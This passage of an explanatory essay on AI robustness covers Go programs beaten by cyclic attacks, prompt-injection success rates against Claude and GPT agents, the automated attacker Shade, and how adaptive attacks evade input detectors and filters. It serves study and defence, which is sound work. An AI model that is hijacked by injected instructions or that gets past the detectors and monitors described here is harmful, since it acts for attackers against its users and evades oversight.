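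Engineers and lawmakers already divide the work in roughly this way. For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera can't see well in low sun or a driver misuses a feature in a foreseeable way. It excludes cybersecurity threats, which are covered by ISO/SAE 21434. Under that standard, engineers list what an attacker could damage, trace the possible routes and rate how feasible each one is. The rating can take into account the attacker's time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the vehicle, none of which applies to a hazard like low sun.

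The European Union's AI Act makes a similar division for high-risk systems. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page calls for resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and separately for cybersecurity measures against attacks, including adversarial examples. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) lists these as two duties, under paragraphs 4 and 5 of the article.

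The methods for checking compliance differ too. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches reliability with stress tests and monitoring for changes in the data, and robustness to manipulation with red-teaming. A count of failures in ordinary conditions doesn't bound the failure rate under attack, so testers have to attack the system, and do it again when attackers learn something new.

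ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 classifier got them wrong, shows why a fixed collection of attacks isn't enough. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 did barely better than guessing on it. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ordinary photographs came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. Later models soon improved on this fixed set, but a real opponent would have looked for new photographs that those models got wrong.

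The way institutions divide their work, however, is only weak evidence about causes. A car that recognises a stop sign on the ground is safer whether the wind or a vandal put it there. The division of standards reflects the different questions engineers have to ask about the two events. They need to know how often the wind blows signs down, but also who would bother to knock one down deliberately and how easily they could do it.

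Separate rules can also leave gaps. Article 15(5) refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's vulnerabilities. A job applicant who words an application to mislead a recruitment system is entitled to apply, so it is less clear that the paragraph covers this case. Legal writers also use the terms inconsistently. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses "robustness" in its discussion of misuse to mean resistance to people who deliberately try to get around safeguards, and covers non-adversarial robustness elsewhere. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects.

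Once engineers have split the problem, they may also decide that half of it doesn't apply to them. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), a method for building safety arguments for autonomous systems, divides a lack of robustness into malicious attacks and natural variation. In its worked example, a track detector, one goal is to argue that attacks aren't relevant to the use. A team with expertise in safety, AI and the field of application has to approve the argument. The list doesn't include security experts, although they are the most likely to recognize that somebody has a motive to attack.

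### Replies from the one-problem side

A missing correlation doesn't prove separate causes, and the overall result in Hesse and colleagues' data hides opposite patterns in two families of networks. Models that resisted attacks better tended to do worse on corrupted images and new domains if they were convolutional networks, the older design, but better on both if they were Transformers. The negative pattern appeared only in convolutional networks trained on the smaller of two common datasets. When Hesse and colleagues limited the comparison to models like those in an earlier study, robustness to attack correlated with robustness to corruption (0.65) and to new domains (0.69).

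The way people build models can also hide a shared cause. Suppose focusing on the object protects a model against both attacks and natural novelty. Some developers also add adversarial training, which helps mainly under attack, while others add varied data, which helps mainly on new domains. Across a large collection of both groups' models, robustness to attacks and robustness to novelty could then be almost uncorrelated, even though focusing on the object helped them all.

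Some evidence supports this shared cause. Hesse and colleagues measured how much each model's accuracy fell when they replaced an image's background with one from another category. Models that relied less on the background did better on all the other measures except calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. They also found that most of the qualities they measured tend to improve together. These results seem to conflict with the finding that adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds. One possible explanation is that good models tend both to focus on the object and to resist attack, while adversarial training produces resistance in a different way.

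The separation by cause is also less clean than the mislabeling experiment suggests. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that many fragile features are entangled with robust ones. An alteration that looks like speckle to a person may be a faint version of a meaningful pattern, such as part of an animal's outline. If so, a developer can't simply delete the fragile features and keep the rest. Crawford and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they trained a model in the ordinary way on images rebuilt to contain only what an attack-resistant model uses. Against small changes, the new model's accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary model. Against larger changes, its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the attack-resistant model.

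These replies weaken the arguments from cause and correlation more than they weaken the argument from remedies. Adversarial training greatly raised one score and barely changed the others, and this result held under the harder attack. Even if both kinds of failure have the same source, the best-known remedy for one doesn't fix the other.

The most serious objection is that these studies define attacks too narrowly. Nearly all of them used small changes to pixels, which Gilmer and colleagues had already criticised as something real attackers rarely need. An opponent who can submit any picture might well try a drawing, and the ordinary models in the vision-language comparison got more than half of the new-domain images wrong. A vision-language model would be more secure against that opponent, despite its lower attack score. The table's distinction between "new domain" and "attack" comes from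 the choice of tests, and an opponent has no reason to use only the kind of image labelled "attack".

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung et al., 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on harder material of this sort, including 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading words attached. The words could be a printed or handwritten label naming something else, so anyone with a pen can carry out the attack. Versions of CLIP trained against pixel attacks were 31.6% accurate on these photographs, worse than ordinary CLIP, and they also did worse on ImageNet-A. The best model overall was SigLIP2, which had no special training against attacks. When Jia and colleagues examined which parts of the labeled pictures the models relied on, they found that CLIP shifted from using the object to using the words. SigLIP2 relied less on the words when the object was clear, but still used them when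 the picture was ambiguous.

This result gives some support to both views. The model that focused better on the object did well against both labels and naturally difficult photographs, as the one-problem view would predict. But training against one kind of attack had made models more vulnerable to another, so "adversarial failure" may be several problems that need different remedies.

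## Whether more capable systems stop being exploitable

SigLIP2 withstood misleading labels without being trained against attacks, apparently because it was better at recognising objects. If better models are usually harder to fool in this way, the argument against relying on familiar conditions may only be temporary. A bank could accept the thief's advantage for a few years and then buy a model good enough to end it.

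Greater capability could remove every error that an opponent can trigger, or it could make the remaining errors so hard to find that few opponents would gain from looking. Go is a good test of whether such errors disappear entirely, because Go programs are far better than any human. AI agents that read untrusted text are a better test of whether errors become harder to exploit, because some developers now publish how often attackers succeed and how many attempts they need.

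### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, uses a neural network to propose moves and estimate who is winning. It can also search through possible continuations before each move, with the amount of search measured in "visits". KataGo learned by playing against itself, which ought to make a program hard to exploit because each copy is trained to beat the other. An idealised version of this method provably ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

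In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually difficult to attack. They trained an attacker program by having it repeatedly play a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves and consulted the copy to predict KataGo's replies. It could make only legal moves and had no access to the numbers inside KataGo's network. Training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

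A game of Go ends when both players pass, and an early version of the attacker exploited this rule. It led KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind under the computer scoring rules, then passed as well and won. This worked 99.9% of the time, and training the attacker used 0.13% of KataGo's training budget. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon and trained a new attacker, which found a much more serious weakness.

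In this *cyclic attack*, KataGo surrounds a small group of the attacker's stones with a ring of its own stones, and the attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger and lets the position develop until the attacker can capture the entire ring with one move, which usually decides the game. The attacker won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman. Even at ten million visits per move, far more than it needs to outplay any human, KataGo lost 72% of games.

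The attacker plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs, so Wang and colleagues ruled out that they had simply trained a stronger player. Human experts also learned the strategy and consistently beat several superhuman programs with it, without a computer's help.

Go is about as restricted as a domain can be. The opponent made only legal moves, under the same rules KataGo had trained on, but could still steer the game towards positions that KataGo misjudged.

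### Three attempts to repair KataGo

Once people knew about the ring, the problem looked fixable, because a human can explain to a novice both the trick and how to defend against it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and trained new attackers against each.

KataGo's developer had already started one of these defences. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent, began from hand-written positions that contained the attack. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then continued training that attacker against the improved program, and the attacker's win rate went from 0% back up to 92%. The extra training took 8% as much computing as the defence, and the new strategy was a slight variation on the old one.

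Another attacker beat the same defence without a ring. It set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then had to capture one back, but Go's rule against repeating an earlier board position made the recapture illegal. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids. The attacker won 91% of games against KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023 at 512 visits per move, above the 64 visits that Tseng and colleagues give as the threshold for superhuman play.

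The researchers built their own defence over nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played the attacker in 18% of its training games and itself in the rest. With a moderate amount of search, the final defender lost only a few percent of games to the earlier attackers. But a new attacker that had played no part in the nine rounds won 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender. It also captured a ring of stones, but in a different arrangement. People find the various arrangements about equally easy to defend against.

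The remaining defence was a new network design. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, which might make it hard to trace a whole ring of stones. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached professional strength but still lost to cyclic attacks.

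Researchers now suspect that self-play itself leaves systems exploitable. If two copies of a program share a blind spot, neither gains by steering the game towards it, so training never corrects it.

The defences helped somewhat. Against KataGo's May 2024 network, the newest tested, the best attacker won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. The original program had lost more often than that, even with over a hundred times as much search. All these attackers could practise against a fixed copy of their target, which is easy with a free program but harder with a company's private system. However, Wang and colleagues found that their attack also beat other Go programs it had never practised against.

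The results are strong evidence that excellent average performance does not remove exploitable errors, but weaker evidence about other kinds of capability. A novice who has lost one ring of stones can usually recognise the next, while KataGo trained on many rings and remained vulnerable to slightly different ones. It lacked the ability to draw a general lesson from examples. Language models may be better at that, and a developer can also describe a trick to them in words.

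### Success within one, ten and a hundred attempts

Developers test this by trying to hijack AI agents with prompt injection. Anthropic publishes results in the system card that accompanies each new model. The November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a test that the security company Gray Swan ran with attacks from a public contest. Thousands of experts had refined attacks against leading models, and Gray Swan selected the ones that worked on several models.

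A single attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. Opus 4.5 still did better than its competitors, whose rates were as high as 92%.

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is

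$$P_k=1-(1-p)^k$$

With *p* at 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The ten-attempt figure is close to the measured one, but the hundred-attempt figure is far too high.

The likeliest reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an agent always gives way in one scenario and never in another. A single attempt succeeds half the time on average, and so does a series of a hundred, because more attempts add nothing in either scenario. If scenario *i* has its own success rate *pᵢ*, the formula for *n* scenarios becomes

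$$P_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[1-(1-p_i)^k\Big]$$

For the same average success rate, this can never give a higher value than the simpler formula, and the gap grows as the scenarios differ more. A simple mixture, shown in the last column below, comes close to the results for Opus 4.5. It assumes that in 63% of the scenarios 7.5% of attempts succeed, and that none succeed in the other 37%.

| Attempts | Measured | All scenarios alike | Two kinds of scenario |
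| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The mixture was built to match the top and bottom rows, so only the middle row tests it. Many other mixtures would fit about as well, including some in which attacks on the hardest scenarios succeed after a few thousand attempts. The attempts may also have resembled one another, so that several failed for the same reason. The results therefore don't show that Opus 4.5 was safe in 37% of the scenarios.

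A success rate for single attempts is still a poor basis for deciding whether to deploy an agent. An opponent who can fail without consequences will keep trying, and if they can choose among scenarios, they will choose one where the agent is weak. The highest *pᵢ* then matters more than the average.

### Newer models against a fixed collection of attacks

By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped using that benchmark because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results on a replacement from Gray Swan, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The figures below therefore come from a different benchmark than those for Opus 4.5.

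On the new benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 5.5% of cases against Opus 4.8, 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. The simple formula predicts about 38% for Sol within 15 attempts, so its scenarios probably differed widely in difficulty too.

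Part of this improvement may come from general capability. Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, resisted attacks better than the other two versions, Terra and Luna, which had attack success rates of 30.4% and 43.9%. But Sol did hardly any better than the older GPT-5.5, at 20.8%. The tenfold gap between Sol and Opus 5 is also hard to explain by capability alone, since both were leading models of the same period. Training specifically against injection is a likelier explanation, and it fits Willison's reading of the email challenge that nobody won.

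The comparison between companies isn't exact. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without extra protection against injection but reached other companies' models through their public services, which may have added some. Anthropic also helped develop the benchmark and published the results.

The age of the attacks matters more. Gray Swan keeps running contests and adds the new attacks to the benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on September 1, uses a version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. On this version, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 4.8% of cases, more than twice the July rate. The rate for Fable 5.1 was 1.0%.

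The new test also included answers from an older model, because Anthropic's software now diverted some requests about sensitive subjects to it. But the older model did about as well as Fable 5.1 on this benchmark, so the new scenarios and attacks probably account for most of the rise in Opus 5's rate.

Anthropic also says that models tend to do worse on the benchmark if contestants attacked them directly, because people tailor attacks to the model they are attacking. To keep the comparison fair, the September results exclude every model that was a target in the contests. That is reasonable for ranking models, but the 1.0% therefore measures how well Fable 5.1 resists attacks designed for other models, while an opponent who wants to break into Fable 5.1 will design attacks specifically for it.

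### The same scenarios with a stronger attacker

Gray Swan also builds an automated attacker called Shade, which improves its attacks through search, trial and error, and advice from people. Anthropic runs it on 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each. In September, Anthropic reported results for the existing version and a stronger one that had trained for longer on more varied attacks. It tested both on the same models and scenarios, with the same number of attempts.

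| Model, reasoning before it acts | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with detectors on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% of attempts, 7 of 40 scenarios | 19.5%, 36 of 40 | 15.8%, 35 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7%, 27 of 40 | 90.9%, 40 of 40 | 18.2%, 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3%, 31 of 40 | 56.9%, 38 of 40 | 12.8%, 36 of 40 |

Sonnet 5 gives the cleanest comparison because none of its requests in the earlier test were diverted to an older model. Its rate rose about 65-fold in the later test. Someone who had seen only the earlier test would have thought it was almost immune.

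Anthropic considers the stronger attacker a stress test rather than a forecast. The attacker had trained on the same scenarios it later competed in, while a real opponent usually doesn't know the target's exact setup and risks discovery with every attempt. This is a fair objection to treating 90.9% as the rate customers should expect, but it is weaker for a widely sold coding agent, because an opponent can buy the same product and practise in private.

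Nasr and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Defences that had looked strong on fixed tests mostly failed against adaptive attacks, which an opponent adjusts after seeing the defence.

The results for Fable 5.1 also show that an attack may not reach the most capable model in a system. Anthropic's software passes requests that appear to concern hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the stronger test, it passed on about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a success.

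That record is less reassuring than it looks, because the software chose which requests to divert and may have diverted the ones that contained the most effective attacks. The test didn't show whether Fable 5.1 would have resisted those too. An opponent also attacks the complete product, not just the model, and here a safeguard against one danger (people who ask for help with hacking) had exposed a weakness to another. Anthropic says it is working on how the safeguards interact.

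The detectors in the last column inspect what an agent reads and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. They stopped most of the attacks that would have succeeded against Opus 5, but few of those that would have succeeded against Sonnet 5. Even with the detectors on, the attacker succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in all 40 scenarios. If the attacker needs only one success, the fall from 90.9% to 18.2% mainly delays it.

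### Why more capable models aren't always harder to attack

An agent's resistance to attack also depends on where it works. Anthropic tested four models in web browsers with attacks by professional testers. Without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% against the less capable Sonnet 5. In the July coding test, the two models' rates had been close, at 0.45% and 0.31%. A company that relied on the coding results would have greatly underestimated how vulnerable Mythos 5 was when browsing the web without safeguards.

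The contrast was even sharper for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. VentureBeat reported that no attack succeeded in a coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

Opus 4.6 may look worse than Opus 4.5 only because the test improved. Anthropic had reported no successful attacks on Opus 4.5 in screen-control tests when the model reasoned at length, but it had also written that it would develop stronger attacks because the old ones no longer succeeded. The two models' figures may therefore come from different attackers.

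More reasoning doesn't help consistently either. In the July coding test, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 17.4% of attempts when it answered directly and 7.0% when it reasoned first. In browsers, they succeeded more often with reasoning (31.5%) than without it (17.8%). More search made KataGo harder to beat in nearly every test, but a Go program's search examines the consequences of legal moves, while an agent reasoning about a web page works with material the attacker may have written.

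Safeguards around the model made a larger difference in browsers. With Anthropic's strongest settings, which combine the detectors with software that blocks dangerous actions, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The Decoder reported this as a possible solution to prompt injection in browsers, but noted that OpenAI had said the problem might never be fully solved.

The attackers made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and none of the 1,290 attempts succeeded. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the success rate is about 0.23% if all the attempts were independent, or 2.3% if each scenario counts as one trial. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. In the September version, the testers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7 and reused them on newer models, so the attacks weren't adapted to the safeguards. One of them still got past the strongest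 settings on Claude Fable 5, after the software had diverted the request to Opus 4.8.

Other testers report successful attacks where the developers' tests find few. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, gives agents long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and tries to make them leak data or tamper with systems. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says no other known benchmark had broken. The company has a commercial interest in showing that such attacks work.

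Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released since September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. It also refused malicious requests to coding and screen-control agents less often than any other model in the comparison, so progress against injected instructions didn't bring equal progress against malicious users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2, released in November, as better at coding, reasoning and vision. Judging by Mythos 5's performance in the browser, those gains alone would be weak grounds for expecting Fable 5.2 to resist attacks.

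### Whether attack or defence gains more from extra computing

Even if errors remain, defenders could win by making them too expensive to find. That depends on how quickly the cost of an attack rises when the defender spends more. Let *D* be the computing that a developer spends on training against attacks, and *A* the computing that an opponent needs to reach some fixed success rate. A simple way to relate them is

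$$A=c\,D^{\beta}$$

where *c* and *β* are constants. If *β* is 1, doubling the defence doubles the cost of an attack. If *β* is ½, the developer has to spend a hundred times as much to make attacks ten times as expensive. Above 1, each increase in spending hurts the opponent more than the developer.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) compared openly available language models of many sizes, mostly on simple classification tasks such as spotting spam. Without special safety training, larger models weren't consistently harder to attack. Adversarial training helped, and larger models needed fewer examples to benefit from it, although each example required more computation. The attack success rate rose smoothly as attackers used more computation, against both ordinary and adversarially trained models.

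Howe and colleagues combined these trends and found that, for every model they studied, attackers gained more from extra computing than defenders did, which corresponds to a *β* below 1 in the notation above. However, the balance moved towards the defender as models grew, and they thought that large, adversarially trained models might eventually have the advantage. This is a projection, because the models they studied were far smaller than today's leading ones. The tasks were also much simpler than an agent's work.

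Attackers also have the advantage at present in the Go experiments. Successful attacks on defended programs took between less than 5% and 26% of the defender's computing. The researchers gave some attackers a head start by building on an earlier attacker, but real opponents can build on earlier work too. After nine rounds of defence, the new attacker needed the equivalent of 500 days on one V100 graphics processor to win more than 60% of games at 256 visits. It learned to beat the defended program at that level sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended one.

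KataGo's user can respond by allowing more search. Tseng and colleagues found that raising the defender's search from 256 visits to 1,024 slightly more than quadrupled the computing the attacker needed. The attacker does that computing once, during training, while the defender does the extra search on every move of every game. If the program plays millions of games, the defender's extra computing soon exceeds the attacker's.

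As with the thief's search for a working payment, making an attack harder deters only opponents who would gain too little to justify the effort. More capable systems with targeted training can therefore deter many opponents even when *β* is below 1, but they are least effective against those with the most to gain.

Attackers also benefit from better AI. The program that beat KataGo used much the same training method as KataGo, and Shade became far more dangerous to the same Claude models within two months of their July results. A bank that waits for a better model will have to test it against thieves who also have better AI.

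## Whether a system can tell when to refuse an input

The bank could have its present model refuse any payment that looks unlike its training data, rather than wait for a better model. This is called *abstention*. The system declines to decide, then usually stops or hands the case to a person. Restricting a system to a particular domain has no effect unless a check like this turns away inputs from outside that domain.

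A few lines of code could enforce the bank's €500 limit, but nobody can write a similarly short check for whether a camera picture resembles the millions of pictures a model learned from. Developers use statistical detectors for that. A detector can only catch inputs that really are unfamiliar, so it won't stop the €490 payment at noon. It might stop the taped stop sign, if it still works against an attacker who has planned for it.

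### How a detector works

A detector gives each input *x* a familiarity score *s(x)* and compares the score with a threshold *τ*:

$$\text{answer with } f(x)\ \text{ if } s(x)\ge\tau,\qquad \text{refuse if } s(x)<\tau$$

A common score for deciding whether to refuse an input is the classifier's own confidence. *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) reports that models trained on CIFAR-10's ten categories had an average confidence of 0.99 on ordinary photographs from those categories and 0.53 on pictures of other things. A threshold between these averages would separate most of the ordinary photographs from the other pictures.

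Developers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. If a bank did this with 100,000 honest payments a day, it would refuse 5,000 of them. A looser threshold would annoy fewer customers but let more unfamiliar payments through.

### The threshold as one more condition to satisfy

Without a detector, an opponent who wants the answer *t* has to find a permitted input *x′* for which *f(x′) = t*. With a detector, the opponent needs

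$$f(x')=t\quad\text{and}\quad s(x')\ge\tau$$

A detector keeps an attacker out only if no input the attacker is permitted to use both passes the detector and fools the classifier. Otherwise, the detector at most makes such an input harder to find. Attack programs usually try to make the classifier as confident as possible in a wrong answer. Sehwag and colleagues point out that if the detector uses this confidence as its score, a successful attack gets past the detector too.

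Researchers tested whether an attacker could fool ODIN, a detector that refines the classifier's confidence score. ODIN caught more than 78% of the unmodified pictures in every unfamiliar collection. The researchers then altered the pictures so that the classifier would assign them to a category the attacker chose. When each colour value could move by up to 8 steps out of 255, ODIN missed between 69% and 82% of the altered pictures from four collections. At 16 steps it missed at least 97%. It did much better on altered random noise, missing 4%. A detector based on a different training method missed at most 48% from any collection.

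The same experiments show why a model that resists attacks on familiar inputs may still need a gate to refuse unfamiliar ones. One network was trained on adversarially altered CIFAR-10 photographs. Attackers got the answer they wanted 22.9% of the time when they started from CIFAR-10 photographs, but 87.9% of the time when they started from random noise. Sehwag and colleagues reduced this weakness by adding adversarially altered images from outside CIFAR-10's ten categories to the training data.

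Newer detectors have the same problem. *TriScore* (2026) combines three signs of unfamiliarity and tests the resulting detector against an attacker who knows about it. The attack is optimized both to fool the classifier and to look familiar to the detector, and the researchers varied the weight on looking familiar. The table shows the share of images that the classifier got wrong and the detector missed, with the detector's threshold set to refuse 5% of familiar images.

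| Network | Attacker ignores the detector | Attacker takes it into account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% |

A developer who tested Swin-T only against the ignorant attacker would have thought the gate stopped most attacks. When an attacker put too much weight on making images look familiar, the rates fell to between 15% and 24%, probably because the altered images no longer fooled the classifier.

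Another kind of detector measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images, rather than the model's confidence. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), such a detector caught all of a set of heavily altered images. When the attacker added a tiny penalty for this distance, the detector caught none, and the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

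Carlini and Wagner had already reported similar results in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), where they bypassed all ten detectors they examined. Many of the detectors failed even against an attacker who knew nothing about them.

Most of these attackers could see inside the network, which a thief facing a bank's private model usually can't. But keeping a model private may protect it less than it seems to. The images designed to get past *TriScore* also got past five standard detectors they weren't designed to fool, at least 99% of the time.

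### Tramèr's reduction

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that, for alterations of limited size, detecting an attack is only slightly easier than answering correctly in spite of it. Detection might seem much easier because a system can refuse an altered input without knowing the correct answer.

Take an ordinary input *x* and a distance *ε*. A detector is robust on *x* if it answers *x* correctly and, for every input within *ε* of *x*, either gives that same answer or refuses. Tramèr showed how to turn any such detector into a classifier that never refuses and is right on every input within *ε/2* of *x*. Suppose an opponent has changed *x* into *x̂*, which is at most *ε/2* away. The classifier works as follows:

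1. Run the detector on *x̂*. If it answers, give that answer.
2. If it refuses, search all inputs within *ε/2* of *x̂* for one that the detector accepts.
3. Give the detector's answer for that input.

The search always succeeds, because *x* is within *ε/2* of *x̂* and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is within *ε/2* of *x̂*, which is within *ε/2* of *x*, so that input is within *ε* of *x*. The detector never gives a wrong answer within that distance, so the classifier's answer is right. The same geometry explains why an error-correcting code that can detect two errors in a message can correct one.

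The classifier is too slow to use in practice. If each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values can stay the same or move one step up or down, the search covers 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 1,400 digits. But Tramèr argues that the theorem is still informative, because nobody knows how to make a classifier robust by giving it more time to answer. The evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited by a lack of data instead, and the slow classifier needs no more data than the detector did. Anyone who claims to have a very robust detector is therefore also claiming a breakthrough in robust classification, usually without realizing it.

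He checked 14 published detectors in this way, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any then known. One detector by Miller and colleagues reportedly handled 75% of CIFAR-10 images correctly against changes of up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of up to 1.45, but the best classifier known at the time reached 30%. Another claim, for handwritten digits, allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large could replace a 3 with an 8. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of them.

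The theorem also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at *ε/2* can be turned into a slow detector that is robust at *ε*, which refuses an input whenever some neighbour within *ε/2* would get a different answer. Mathematically proven results for classifiers and detectors fit this relationship well. One classifier provably classified 39% of images correctly under changes of up to 4 steps in each colour value, and another group's detector was provably robust to changes of up to 8 steps on 37% of images.

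The option to refuse therefore lets a system withstand changes to its inputs that are about twice as large. But the proof needs a proper measure of distance between inputs, and Tramèr notes that the size of a sticker isn't one, so the proof doesn't cover tape on a stop sign or a thief who composes a payment from scratch.

Developers often put a small, fast filter in front of a large language model to catch malicious prompts. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models an opponent can write harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. Recognising the harm takes more computation than such a filter can do. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way. Their result rules out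 a general guarantee for fast filters but leaves open how well they work on the models that companies sell.

### A guarantee for arbitrary inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved in *Beyond Perturbations* that, despite the attacks on detectors, a system for refusing inputs can come with a guarantee when opponents may submit any input.

In their setting, a learner first trains a classifier on *n* labeled examples. Then *n* ordinary test inputs arrive, and an opponent who knows the classifier, the training data and the algorithm replaces as many of them as he likes with inputs of his choice. The learner sees the whole batch, without labels, before deciding which inputs to refuse. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the share of the batch that it answers wrongly is at most *ε\**, and so is the share of the original ordinary inputs that it would refuse, where

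$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2(2n)}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

Here *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails because the samples were unlucky. The *VC dimension*, *d*, measures how flexible the learner's class of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every combination of yes and no. If the rules multiply ten facts about a payment by weights and compare the total with a threshold, *d* is 11.

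With *d* at 11, a million training payments, a million test payments and a *δ* of 1%, the square root is 0.0215 and the other term is negligible. The bank would wrongly answer at most about 2.1% of the batch and refuse at most about 2.1% of ordinary payments, whatever the thief sent. To lower both limits to 0.1%, it would need about 670 million labeled payments and as many unlabeled ones.

Seeing the batch is essential. If the learner had to fix its refusals in advance, an opponent could find one accepted error and fill the whole batch with copies. The algorithm, called Rejectron, uses the batch to look for rivals to its own classifier:

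1. Find another rule in the class that agrees with the classifier on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share *ε\** of the test inputs it still accepts.
2. Refuse every input on which the two disagree.
3. Repeat until no such rule exists.

The true rule is in the class and agrees with the classifier on the training examples, so if the classifier were wrong on more than *ε\** of the accepted inputs, the true rule would be a rival and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron never refuses a training example, so it seldom refuses ordinary test inputs, which come from the same distribution.

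A thief who sent the same wrongly approved payment 30,000 times would make up 3% of the batch, so Rejectron would refuse all the copies. If he sent it 20,000 times, every copy could get through without violating the guarantee, and at €490 each he would collect €9.8 million. The theorem limits how often an opponent can exploit errors, which a measured failure rate cannot do, but the losses it allows may still be large.

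Goldwasser and colleagues also tested the idea on handwritten letters. In one test, a simulated spammer found letters that the classifier misclassified and repeated them many times. In another, the inputs included capital letters, although the training data had only lowercase ones. A simple version of the method was highly accurate on what it accepted and mostly refused the repeated errors or the capitals. It is one of the few remedies that treat natural novelty and attacks alike, but it gives no special protection to legitimate inputs that are unusual. If 10% of a batch differs from ordinary payments because of Christmas shopping, the bank may refuse up to 12.1% of the batch.

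### What the guarantee assumes and costs

The proof assumes that some rule in the class answers every input correctly and that this rule doesn't change. A thief can break the second assumption, as with the correction for drift. If even the best rule errs at a rate *η*, no method can guarantee rates of error and refusal below the order of √*η*. For example, if the unavoidable error rate is one in 10,000, errors and refusals could be on the order of one in a hundred.

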